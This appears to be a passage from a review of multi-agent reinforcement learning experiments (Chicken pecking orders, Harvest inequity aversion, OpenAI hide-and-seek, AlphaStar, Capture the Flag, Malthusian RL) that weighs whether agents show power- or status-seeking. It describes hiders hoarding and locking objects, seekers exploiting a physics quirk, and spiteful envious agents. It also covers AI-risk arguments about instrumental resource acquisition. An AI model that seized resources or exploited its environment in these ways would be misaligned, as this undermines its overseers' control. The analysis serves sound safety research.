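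The payoffs explain why two such agents settle into unequal roles. If an opponent plays hawk with probability $p$, playing hawk earns $5(1-p) - 10p$ on average and playing dove earns $-2p$. Hawk is better when $p$ is below 5/13, or about 0.38. If agent A plays hawk against B half the time and B plays hawk against A a quarter of the time, B does better by playing dove more often, and A does better by playing hawk more often. Each change increases the benefit of the other, until A always plays hawk against B and B always plays dove.

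Rachum and colleagues counted one agent as dominant over another if their rates of playing hawk differed by more than 55 percentage points. In the populations they show in detail, every pair developed such a relationship. The agents' overall rates of aggression settled at roughly evenly spaced levels, as in a pecking order among hens. The 300 populations produced 248 different hierarchies, none of which appeared more than three times. Six agents can be ranked in 720 ways, and 300 random rankings would be expected to include about 245 different ones, so which agent ranked highest seems to have been close to random.

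However, the form of the hierarchies was far from random. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. If dominance in each of the 15 pairs had been decided by a separate coin toss, about 98% of hierarchies would contain a cycle. An agent that dominated one opponent must therefore have been more likely to dominate the others. This is probably because each agent uses one network for all five opponents, so what it learns about one partly carries over to the rest.

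The researchers tested whether the hierarchies depended on recognising individuals by replacing the opponent's number with a random one in a varying share of episodes. They trained ten populations at each of eleven levels of accuracy, from no information to perfect information. Dominance relationships weakened as agents became less able to identify their opponents reliably.

Hierarchies could also outlast most of their members. Rachum and colleagues took a few trained agents out of a population and placed them among untrained ones, which took over the numbers of the missing members. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the relationships among the newcomers matched those among the original holders of their numbers in a median of 80% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The experienced agents treated each newcomer as they had treated its predecessor. They played hawk against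 newcomers with low-ranking numbers, which lost 10 points whenever they fought back, and dove against those with high-ranking numbers. The newcomers apparently applied what they learned from these encounters to each other.

Rachum and colleagues also found that in populations of twelve agents, as in groups of twelve male mice, the top and bottom ranks were the least likely to be part of a cycle. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the learning rate that made the agents most similar to the mice.

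### Is a pecking order a sign of status-seeking?

The agents were rewarded only with points from each round, not for rank. They could not see ranks or watch the others play. "Rank" is the researchers' summary of 15 relationships, and each agent knew about only its own five. An agent that learned a good response to each number it encountered would end up with a place in the hierarchy without having any representation of it.

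The order also did not reduce the group's total payoff. A pair earns the most, 3 points in total, when one player plays hawk and the other yields by playing dove, though the benefits are very unequal. Two doves earn 0 and two hawks lose 20. This version of Chicken therefore fails the third condition for a social dilemma, since $2R = 0$ is less than $T + S = 3$.

Status-seeking would mean pursuing a higher position for its own sake, even when it brings no benefit. In this game a high rank always brings more points, so seeking status and seeking points predict the same behaviour at the top. The predictions differ slightly at the bottom, where a subordinate that wanted rank might keep challenging its superiors despite the losses, but the trained subordinates mostly gave way. Rachum and colleagues suggest several possible extensions, including a game in which dominance has disadvantages. If agents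 trained in the original game still fought for the top place when it lost them points, and kept doing so after more training, that would be much better evidence of a disposition to seek status.

Of these results, the carry-over between opponents comes closest to a general trait. An agent that has often won by playing hawk seems more ready to play hawk against a different opponent. This could be a first step towards a disposition to dominate, but it could equally be a crude initial estimate of how unfamiliar opponents behave, which is then corrected by experience. The opponents were also all playing the same game, and a tendency to attack in one game is still far from a tendency to seek power in another.

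### What had to be added before agents held back

Learning agents that compete for a scarce resource do not always fight over it or deplete it. In several experiments, agents learned to leave apples on the trees, but the designers had changed the agents' rewards.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula that the economists Fehr and Schmidt had devised to explain why people turn down unfair gains. In a group of $N$, agent $i$ with reward $r_i$ experiences

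$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

The $\alpha$ term penalizes an agent for having less than others, and the $\beta$ term penalizes it for having more. Hughes and colleagues liken these penalties to envy and guilt, respectively. Both are part of the agent's internal reward and don't affect the apple count. Since agents rarely pick apples at the same moment, the researchers compared running totals of recent rewards instead of rewards at single steps.

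They tested these agents in Harvest, a five-player version of the commons game in which a beam hit fines a player 50 points instead of removing it, and the shooter loses 1. Agents overharvested when they were rewarded only for apples. Making all five averse to having more than others helped a little. It helped much more to make just one averse to having less, because that agent fined the others for overharvesting and they learned to leave more apples.

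The formula shows why an envious agent fines neighbours that overharvest. The values that worked best were $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. Suppose one agent has recently collected 5 apples, a neighbour 11 and the other three 3 each. The envy term subtracts $5/4 \times 6 = 7.5$ from the agent's reward. If the agent gives up 1 point to fine the neighbour 50, the neighbour falls far behind and the total penalty shrinks to about 0.6. The fine arrives while the neighbour is overharvesting, so the neighbour doesn't have to connect its picking with the orchard's depletion several hundred steps later. When the researchers delayed the envy signal, the benefit disappeared.

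The group lost so many points to fines while showing this restraint that its total reward was far lower than its apple count. Agents with this internal reward could also be spiteful. In a small side experiment, one player could press a button that destroyed the uneaten apples of a richer player in another room. Agents rewarded only for apples had no reason to press it, but envious agents did, although it gained them no apples. This behavior is closer to a concern with relative standing than anything in the pecking-order experiment, and it arose because the designers put relative standing into the reward.

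Later work suggests that envy is an unreliable basis for conservation. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained seven agents in a similar game with the same fines. Inequity-averse agents that could see everyone's rewards either almost stopped harvesting or fired at each other, and the group ended with an average total of −1,935 points. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined a concern for fairness with a direct reward for other agents' gains, and based both on expected future rewards instead of past ones. Their agents collected more than inequity-averse ones and shared it more equally.

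McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) found in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* that rewarding agents for others' gains has its own difficulty. They gave each agent a target for how reward should be divided between itself and the rest of its group, expressed as an angle. A target of 0° gives everything to the agent, 45° gives equal shares, and 90° gives everything to others. Each agent's reward was what it earned from apples minus a penalty for departing from its target. Agents from populations of 30 played in groups of five in HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate clumps of apples.

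| Population in HarvestPatch | Total reward of the group | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 |
| Mixed, with an average of 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 |

The uniform altruists harvested the most apples, but a few agents received nearly all of them. Because each agent wanted the others to have the apples, most learned to hold back, and a small number specialised in eating. Mixed populations shared the harvest more evenly, with a median reward of 27.8, compared with 15.8 in uniform populations. In one mixed population that the researchers studied closely, agents with higher angles were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch and kept further away from the others.

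McKee and colleagues credit the variety of motives, but they trained no uniform population at 75°, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety. At 45°, where they trained both kinds, the mixed populations averaged 764 and the uniform ones 666, a difference well within the variation between runs. Varied behaviour alone does not seem to help. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* that agents trained in larger populations behaved more differently from one another, yet earned the same in HarvestPatch as agents trained only with copies of themselves.

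The selfish populations of 2020 fired often at the start, lost points for it and soon stopped. They then overharvested, with no recovery like the one in the original commons game. In that game a hit removes a competitor from the map, so firing benefits the shooter and indirectly protects the stock. Under the 2020 rule, a fine leaves the competitor in place and the shooter loses a point. The same kind of selfish reward led to growing violence when hits removed competitors and to peaceful overharvesting when they only imposed fines, as one would expect if the shooting was a tactic.

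Some designers reward good conduct more directly. Wu and Silva gave their agents fixed rules for judging each other. An agent lost standing if another saw it take one of the last two apples in view or shoot an agent in good standing, and it gained standing by leaving such an apple alone. Its average reputation, between −1 and 1, was added to its reward at every step. Groups with reputations collected more than 110 apples per agent, over twice as many as groups without. When every opinion reached the whole population, the harvest was largest but less equally divided, possibly because an agent with a bad reputation became a target everywhere. A perfect reputation added as much reward at every step as collecting an apple, and episodes lasted many hundreds of steps, so reputation could contribute more to an agent's total reward than its harvest did.

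Instead of writing such rules by hand, Caftory and colleagues compared whole episodes by how many apples the group had collected. They then trained a network to predict a reward for each action, so that the rewards in each episode would add up to the same ranking. The agents learned from these predicted rewards instead of from apples, and the PPO agents that had been stuck in the tragedy escaped it. In one of two versions of the method, the network learned to give less reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one with four neighbours, although it was given no information about how apples regrow. The designers still had to choose what counted as a good outcome for the group. When they compared episodes only by the size of the harvest, equality steadily declined in the other version of the method.

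Only the agent alone on its map and the tagger with its own territory learned to conserve apples when apples were their only reward. Agents that shared an orchard and could not keep each other out needed an additional motive, which a designer had to supply. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether a population of learning agents could evolve an aversion to inequity on its own.

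## Strategy and counter-strategy in hide-and-seek

In the apple games, an agent could do little except move, pick apples and fire a beam. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) had two teams play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world with boxes and ramps. Over hundreds of millions of rounds, the teams kept finding new uses for these objects. Some of the most effective strategies were to take objects away from the other team.

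### The rules

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a square arena 18 metres across. The arena has two ramps and between three and nine boxes, and the walls, rooms and starting positions change from round to round. An agent can move, turn, drag a nearby object, or lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

A round lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns anything, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the arena. At each step after that, each hider earns 1 point if the whole team is out of sight and loses 1 if a seeker sees any of them. The seekers get the opposite. Agents lose 10 points if they stray too far outside the arena, and they earn nothing for touching objects.

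Unlike Gathering, this is a zero-sum game between the teams, so learning to thwart the other side is part of the task.

All the agents share one neural network, which receives the agent's team as part of its input. Hiders and seekers improve together, which is a simple form of self-play. Training uses PPO with a discount factor of 0.998, so a point that arrives 96 steps later still counts for 0.83. Under the 0.99 used in Gathering, it would count for 0.38. Work done before the seekers wake can therefore gain value from the hiding that follows. Agents with separate networks went through the same stages but needed more training.

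### Six stages

| Stage | What the agents learned | Episodes of training by then | The problem this created |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run | From the start | Hiders in the open are easy to see |
| 2 | Hiders build forts by locking boxes together or against walls | About 25 million | Seekers cannot see in or get through |
| 3 | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in | About 100 million | A fort no longer protects the hiders |
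| 4 | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | About 110 million | Seekers cannot bring a ramp to the fort |
| 5 | Seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then ride the box to the fort | About 380 million | Any loose box can carry a seeker |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes and ramps before the seekers can move | Later still | Seekers have no movable objects left |

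Riding a box, which Baker and colleagues call surfing, exploits a quirk of the simulation. An agent can move even when it is off the ground, and a box it is holding beneath it moves too. The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last.

Each discovery became worthwhile only because of the one before. While hiders were still running about in the open, a seeker that fetched a ramp lost time it could have spent chasing. Once the hiders had sealed themselves in, seekers that stayed outside lost a point on each of the remaining 144 steps, finishing with −144. If they climbed in after 60 of those steps and kept a hider in view, they would finish with +24. But a seeker had to discover this by accident, by dragging a ramp to the right spot and climbing it, which took about 75 million episodes. The hiders learned a counter in only 10 million more, probably because they had already learned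 to drag and lock things while building forts.

The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to defend themselves by locking all the boxes, probably because one or two hiders often ran out of time. Larger teams divided the work. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes during the preparation time than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

### Problems that the players make for each other

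Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) named this process an autocurriculum in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks that a researcher arranges so that a program can learn something too hard to learn all at once. An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that learners create for one another as they adapt. In hide-and-seek, the rules and the reward stayed the same throughout training, and the task got harder only because the opponents improved.

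Leibo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a one-player game in which the goal is to surround as much of a 19-by-19 board as possible with black stones. Once the player learns to line the edge, there is nothing left to learn. If a second player adds a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which people have studied for millennia.

Competition does not guarantee progress, however. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that learns to beat rock with paper gives its opponent a reason to switch to scissors, which makes rock useful again. Programs can cycle in the same way if they forget how to beat strategies they have not met recently. Developers therefore often train them against older versions as well, and league training extends this to a whole population of opponents. Hide-and-seek seems to have avoided cycling because the last defence includes the earlier one, since a hider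 that locks everything also locks the ramps. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the game offers a limited range of strategies and is unlikely to produce a seventh stage in its present form.

Leibo and colleagues also mention a theory that human intelligence grew through an arms race, as people competed to outwit one another and climb a dominance hierarchy. The theory explains why the competitors became cleverer, but not why they competed for rank. Competition was likewise built into hide-and-seek, where the reward fixed the teams' goals in advance and the teams kept finding new ways to achieve them.

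### Denying objects to an opponent

In the fourth stage, the hiders spend part of their preparation time, while the seekers are still frozen, hauling away ramps they have no use for. In the sixth, they lock boxes they will not need. Someone who watched only one such round might well think the hiders were hoarding.

Several writers on AI safety have cited the experiment as an early case of an AI system seeking resources or power. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith calls the boxes and ramps "resources" because what happens to them greatly affects the reward, and argues that the agents discovered that controlling them was useful. He adds that competition gives an agent a reason to control even things useful only to its opponent, which could matter in a conflict between humans and AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses hide-and-seek to illustrate power-seeking, which it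 describes as a tendency to keep options open and acquire resources whatever the goal. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes the hiders' tool use as an instrumental goal (one pursued as a means to an end) that made them more powerful.

These writers are right that the agents learned to control objects purely because control led to reward. Describing control as keeping options open fits the fourth stage less well, because locking a ramp at the edge of the arena gives the hiders nothing new to do and only takes an option away from the seekers.

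The order of the stages also counts against a general drive for control. Hiders could lock objects from the time they built their first forts, but they did not routinely put ramps out of reach until seekers began to climb them, about 75 million episodes later. They secured the spare boxes only after seekers had started to ride them. Within a round, hiders take these precautions before seekers pose any threat, but they do so after millions of earlier rounds in which hiders who took no precautions were caught. This evidence is limited because 96 steps is a short time, and hiders with a slight tendency to control objects might not have had time to act on it.

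Hiders and seekers share a network, which puts ramps out of reach when it controls a hider and fetches them when it controls a seeker. This is further evidence that the agents had no fixed way of treating the objects.

Carlsmith is cautious about how much the experiment proves. He writes that it is unclear how much planning to attribute to these agents, and that the trainers were not trying to discourage them from seizing objects. If anything, the set-up looks designed to test whether agents would learn to use tools.

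Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects more generally that showing a resource would help an agent reach its goals does not show that the agent will pursue it, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. For example, Thorstad could use more money but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because fairness, the law and other people's welfare also matter.

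The hiders pursued what was useful to them, and they had almost no reason not to. Seizing a ramp took only time, and the seekers' results affected the hiders' reward in only one way: the hiders gained when the seekers lost. The experiment therefore cannot show how far an agent with several aims would go to gain control.

### When the game had food in it

Boxes and ramps are useful in hide-and-seek, but they are not worth points. Baker and colleagues also tried three versions of the game with food that was worth points.

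In the first, five food pellets lay near the centre of the arena. Each earned the hiders an extra point per step, but only while a hider was near it and the whole team was out of sight. The hiders learned to build their fort around the food and eat inside it. During training, the amount they ate first fell as the seekers got better at chasing, rose when the hiders learned to build forts, levelled off when the seekers learned to use ramps, and rose again when the hiders learned to lock the ramps away.

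In the second version, a single food pellet reappeared elsewhere in a central square whenever a hider ate it, so the three hiders had to enclose the whole square to be sure of the food. They learned to do this when the square's sides were a fifth as long as the arena's (4% of the floor), and learned about three times faster when the sides were a sixth as long. When the sides were a quarter as long (about 6% of the floor), they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. The larger fort may not have been worth the effort, or the agents may never have discovered it; the published results do not settle which.

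The third version had no hiding. Fifty food pellets were scattered across the middle of a walled room, and the two seekers earned 3 points each time either of them collected one. The three hiders lost whatever the seekers gained, so they had to guard the pellets, which they could not eat themselves. Each round lasted 200 steps. Only the hiders could move during the first 100 steps, and only the seekers could move during the last 60.

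The hiders pushed the frozen seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes, although Baker and colleagues had expected them to build a large fort over as much of the food as possible. While two hiders pushed, the third followed at a distance and then fetched a box to close off the corner without blocking its teammates' way out. The hiders probably learned this strategy because enclosing the seekers took less material than enclosing the food. The food was spread over about 44% of the floor, whereas two long boxes were enough to shut in both seekers.

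Imprisoning the seekers is weaker evidence about scarcity than the behavior in the apple games, even though it looks more aggressive than anything in them. Agents in Gathering attacked to get more apples, but the guards had no use for the food. They were rewarded for keeping it from the seekers, and imprisoning the seekers was the surest way to do that.

### How much training and variety it took

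The six stages did not appear under all conditions. The network had 1.6 million parameters, nearly fifty times as many as the Gathering networks, and each update used a batch of 64,000 short stretches of play by default. In a timed run, the agents took 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours to reach the fourth stage. Halving the batch made little difference to the number of episodes required, but with batches of 16,000 or 8,000, training never converged.

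During training, a second network estimates future reward. It normally receives information about the whole arena, including whatever the walls hide from the agents. When the researchers limited it to what each agent could see, the agents did not get past the third stage with the same amount of computation.

Less varied worlds produced fewer stages:

| Players per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Inner walls | Stages reached |
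|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, varied shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, varied shapes | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, varied shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

In the fourth of these worlds, the hiders ran around holding boxes in front of them as shields and never built a fort. Baker and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, which helps agents come across rare but useful actions. The walls may also matter because a hider with a wall behind it needs fewer boxes to complete a fort, while a lone hider in an empty arena may not have time to build one.

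The arena also determined how the hiders learned to keep the ramp from the seekers. In a simpler version with one fixed room, the agents could not lock the ramp, so the hiders pulled it into the room with them and then blocked the doors with boxes.

### What carried over to other tasks

To find out whether the agents had learned anything useful outside the game, Baker and colleagues devised five single-agent tests in the same simulated world, each with its own reward. In four of them, they reset the last layer of the trained network and then trained the network further on the new task. In the counting test, they froze the network and trained only a small added component that read the answer from the network's memory.

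"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" compared the results of agents trained in hide-and-seek with those of agents without earlier training and agents trained by curiosity, which had earned an internal reward for reaching situations they had rarely seen.

| Test | The task | How the hide-and-seek network did |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls, then report how many went each way | Slightly worse than the curious network |
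| Lock and Return | Find and lock a box, then go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from Blueprint | Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as the untrained network, reached slightly later |

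The last result is the most surprising, because the agents had built shelters throughout most of their training. Baker and colleagues suspect that the network's skills are "entangled", so further training cannot easily separate shelter-building from the rest of the game. They also tested versions of the network from each of the six stages. The final version did 20% better than the first at Lock and Return, which requires memory and navigation. In the two building tests, the version from the first stage, before any agent had used a tool, did about as well as the later ones.

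These tests measured skills rather than dispositions. Each test gave the agent a new task, and four of the five also retrained the network, which could have erased an old inclination before anyone noticed it. In two of the tests, the task was to lock boxes, so an agent inclined to lock every object would have looked competent.

The researchers also ran the trained agents, without further training, in arenas with more hiders, ramps or boxes than they had encountered before. The hiders' reward declined only gradually. But the seekers were still hunting in these arenas, so locking objects was still useful, and the hiders would have behaved the same way whether they locked objects as a tactic or out of habit.

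*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* uses the term "intrinsification" for the possibility that an AI system comes to value power for its own sake because power regularly coincided with reward during training, a possibility Carlsmith also raises. It compares this to people coming to want money even when there is nothing they wish to buy. Hide-and-seek provides this kind of correlation, since hiders that controlled the right objects won more often over a very large number of rounds. Testing whether hiders had come to value control for its own sake would require situations in which controlling objects did not help them win.

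Thorstad cites a similar experiment in a different game, in which Langosco and colleagues studied an agent trained to open chests with keys. In a world with plenty of keys, the agent kept collecting them and ignored the chests. An equivalent test for the hiders would freeze the seekers for the whole round and subtract a small amount of reward for each lock, with no further training. Hiders that kept locking ramps would have at least a habit. Ambition would require more, such as trying to control whatever mattered in a game with no ramps or boxes. Thorstad expects broadly trained systems to make mistakes like the key-collecting agent's less often, and notes that many of the known cases involve very simple agents. The hide-and-seek network, which had experience of only one game, is simple enough to be a reasonable place to look for such mistakes.

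## League training and selection among populations of agents

In hide-and-seek, agents kept improving by playing against current versions of themselves because each new defence also worked against earlier threats. In many other games, an agent can keep beating its latest opponent without getting any stronger. Researchers have addressed this by training populations of agents. Some of their methods also replace losing agents with altered copies of winning ones. This selection can change what an agent is rewarded for, so in principle it could favour agents that seek to dominate.

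### Why self-play can go in circles

Self-play assumes that if each version of an agent beats the one before it, each version also beats all the earlier ones. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) calls this property transitivity. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive. An agent that switches from rock to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock beats its previous version each time but ends up where it started.

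One remedy, called fictitious self-play, trains the agent against all its past versions equally often. In rock-paper-scissors, if one past version plays rock and the next plays paper, the best reply is paper again, which beats the first and draws with the second. Scissors becomes the best reply only when paper players outnumber rock players by more than two to one. The agent therefore switches moves less and less often, and the mixture of its past versions approaches one third each of rock, paper and scissors, which no opponent can exploit.

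The strategy game StarCraft II has similar cycles of strategies on a much larger scale. Two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. In simplified terms, an early attack beats a player who has invested everything in economic growth, growth beats a player who has spent heavily on defences, and defences beat the early attack. Training an agent against all its past versions equally often would keep it from cycling between strategies here too, but would waste most games on opponents it already beats easily.

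### AlphaStar's league

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft program. AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. Imitation alone placed it above 84% of ranked human players.

The agents then trained by reinforcement learning, receiving 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount for long games. Main agents also received extra reward in some games for following a strategy taken from a human game, and all agents were penalized for straying from the imitation policy. These additions kept a wide range of human strategies in use, which mattered because random trial and error would almost never produce the thousands of steps needed, for example, to build an air force and use it well.

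Twelve agents learned at the same time, four for each of StarCraft's three races (factions with different units). Each agent regularly added a frozen copy of itself to the league as a permanent opponent. Training produced almost 900 of these copies in 44 days.

| Type of agent | Number | Opponents | After adding a copy to the league |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), and past main agents it can no longer beat or past main exploiters (15%) | Carries on learning |
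| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or their past versions while it is still weak | Starts again from the imitation policy |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | Starts again with a probability of 25% |

A main exploiter only has to find a weakness in the main agents, and may use a trick that would fail against other opponents. The main agents later play against a frozen copy of the exploiter and learn to defend themselves. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat.

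### Choosing the hardest opponents

When agent $A$ plays past members of the league, it meets opponent $B$ with probability

$$\frac{f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C} f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C])}, \qquad f(x) = (1-x)^p$$

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents $C$. The lower $A$'s chance of beating an opponent, the more often the two meet, and a larger $p$ makes the preference stronger. With $p = 2$, chosen here for illustration, and three candidates, the rule gives these shares:

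| $A$'s chance of winning | Weight $(1-x)^2$ | Share of games |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 28% |
| 20% | 0.64 | 71% |

The rule matters most when one rare strategy defeats an otherwise strong agent. Suppose $A$ beats 99 opponents 90% of the time and always loses to the hundredth. If $A$ played every opponent equally often, it would meet the hundredth in only 1% of its games and could win 89% overall without ever beating it. Under the rule, the 99 easy opponents have a combined weight of 0.99 and the hard one has a weight of 1, so $A$ plays the hard one in about half its games.

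Main exploiters and struggling main agents sometimes use $f(x) = x(1-x)$ instead, which favours opponents of about equal strength. An agent that loses every game learns little about which of its actions were good.

### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the method in a smaller experiment with one map and one race. They measured strength with Elo ratings, in which a larger lead means a higher expected share of wins. They measured forgetting as each agent's lowest win rate against its own past versions.

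| Opponents during training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, mostly the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current version, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced a strong agent that had forgotten how to beat some of its predecessors. Playing only past versions prevented much of the forgetting but slowed learning, and a mixture of the two methods did well on both measures. Adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824.

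Human data made an even larger difference. An agent trained without it reached a rating of only 149, on a scale where a program that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent scores 418. Competition improved strategies that people had already invented, but on its own it produced only weak play in this experiment.

In the full league, about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles included at least one exploiter, while only about 200 involved main agents alone. These counts cover only cycles in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. The main agents had therefore mostly avoided such cycles among themselves, while the exploiters continued to pose specialised threats to them.

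AlphaStar then played people on the game's official online service under anonymous accounts. Its final version won 25 of 30 games with the Protoss race and 18 of 30 with each of the other two. These results placed it above 99.8% of ranked players and in Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races. Because opponents did not know whom they were facing, the games did not test how well it would perform against someone who had studied its weaknesses.

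The method takes a lot of computing power. Each of the twelve agents played 16,000 games at once. *TStarBot-X* (2020) rebuilt the league with less computing power, and a single training period for the exploiters took more than ten days. Shorter periods left the exploiters too weak to keep up with the main agent.

### Did AlphaStar want resources?

StarCraft is designed around acquiring resources and destroying rivals, so AlphaStar's play looks ambitious. The mix of units the agents built changed as training progressed, and it changed especially fast for the exploiters. The experiment also included more colourful strategies, such as attacking early with defensive cannons, but the researchers chose these by hand for a set of test opponents.

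Vinyals and colleagues report no attempts by agents to control more resources than helped them win. Agents earned no points for gathering minerals by itself, and they kept nothing they gathered after the match ended. Before they played for reward, the agents had already learned to gather by copying people, so this behaviour did not originate in competition between agents.

To test whether AlphaStar seeks resources beyond what it needs to win, researchers could put it in a game it had effectively won, with the last enemy building undefended, and see whether it kept expanding its economy instead of finishing. Even if it did, it could have learned the habit from human games, in which players often build more than they turn out to need.

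### Evolving rewards in Capture the Flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) let selection adjust their agents' rewards, whereas AlphaStar's designers chose the rewards themselves. The agents played Capture the Flag in a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two each try to take the flag from the other team's base and carry it to their own. A tagged player drops any flag it is carrying and returns to its base after a delay.

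Each game lasts 4,500 steps, so the final result gives an agent very little information about which of its actions mattered. Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing. The researchers therefore gave each agent an internal reward for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent or seeing the other team capture a flag. The size of these rewards varied between agents, so one might receive 0.3 for a tag and 4 for a capture, while another received 2 and 1.

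The method, population-based training, has two loops. In the inner loop, reinforcement learning changes agent $p$'s policy to increase its expected internal reward,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, w_p(\rho_{p,t})\right]$$

where $\rho_{p,t}$ is the event at step $t$ and $w_p$ gives the agent's value for it. The outer loop ignores these values and considers only how likely the agent's team is to win. It periodically compares two of the 30 agents. If one is sufficiently weaker, it receives a copy of the stronger agent's network, internal rewards and training settings. The outer loop then raises or lowers some of the copied values by 20%, each with a probability of 5%, and the agent trains for at least 1,000 games before it can change again.

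Reinforcement learning alone could not have made these changes to the rewards. Suppose two agents are identical except that one values tagging twice as much, and that this agent wins 60% of their games. More training won't change how much the other agent values tagging, because that value is part of the reward it is trained to maximize. Copying the winner's rewards can double that value in one step. A preference can therefore spread through the population because it helps agents win, even if no agent would have learned it from its own rewards.

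League training does not spread preferences this way. When one of AlphaStar's main exploiters succeeds, the league keeps a frozen copy as an opponent and resets the exploiter to the imitation policy, so no agent continues training from the successful version.

### What changed in the agents' rewards

Early in training, the agents put a large value on picking up the opponents' flag. This value later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture both roughly doubled. The agents also learned early to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Midway through training, they often followed a teammate, then mostly stopped. By the end, they spent more time defending their own base, which fits the increased penalty for opposing captures.

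The trained agents won more often than strong human players. Teams of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags than the teams of two humans they played against. Fast and accurate tagging accounted for part of this advantage, but the agents still won more often than people when the researchers reduced the agents' tagging accuracy to a human level.

Jaderberg and colleagues also had trained agents play on maps without opponents, where two teammates simply fetched as many flags as they could:

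| How the agents had trained | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play with Quake's standard points | 9 |
| Population-based training with standard points | 14 |
| Population-based training with evolved rewards | 23 |
| The same, with a network that works at two speeds | 37 |
| The two-speed network, trained only to fetch flags | 44 |

The second and third rows isolate the effect of evolving the rewards, which raised the score from 14 to 23. The fourth row is relevant to ambition because its agents had trained entirely against opponents, yet without any they did nearly as well as agents trained only to fetch. Any habits of guarding and waiting they had formed did not hurt their performance much. The test cannot rule out a preference for combat, because it included no opponents.

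A doubled reward for tagging is the closest thing to evolved aggression in this experiment. Tagging stops an opponent from scoring and can recover a flag, so agents that valued it more probably won more often. Chance may also have played a part, because an agent's network and rewards are copied together. An unhelpful preference can spread if an agent that has it happens to play well, much as a harmless gene spreads when it sits beside a useful one. The twofold change also seems fairly modest, given that the agents' starting values for each event varied by a factor of up to 100.

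The researchers also limited which rewards could evolve. They decided in advance which events counted as good and which as bad, and multiplying a value by 0.8 or 1.2 changes its size but never its sign. No agent could therefore evolve a negative reward for capturing flags. Nor could any evolve a reward for high rank or for having many copies of itself, because neither was among the 13 events.

### When success leads to crowding

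*Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat et al., 2018) links success to population size. The method takes its name from Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that rising incomes make populations grow until the gains are gone. Agents belong to species and live on separate islands, each a copy of the same game. All members of a species share one network. If a species earns more reward on one island than on another, more of its members go there in the next round.

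For each species, a weight $w_i$ for each island $i$ determines the share of members sent there:

$$\mu(i) = \frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}}$$

The method raises the weight of islands where a species' members score above the species' overall average. In a hypothetical example, a species has 50 members on each of two islands, and they score 6 points each on the first and 4 on the second. If the update raises the first island's weight by 0.2 and lowers the second's by the same amount, about 60 of the 100 members will go to the first island next time. With more members competing for the same food, each may score less unless they find a better strategy.

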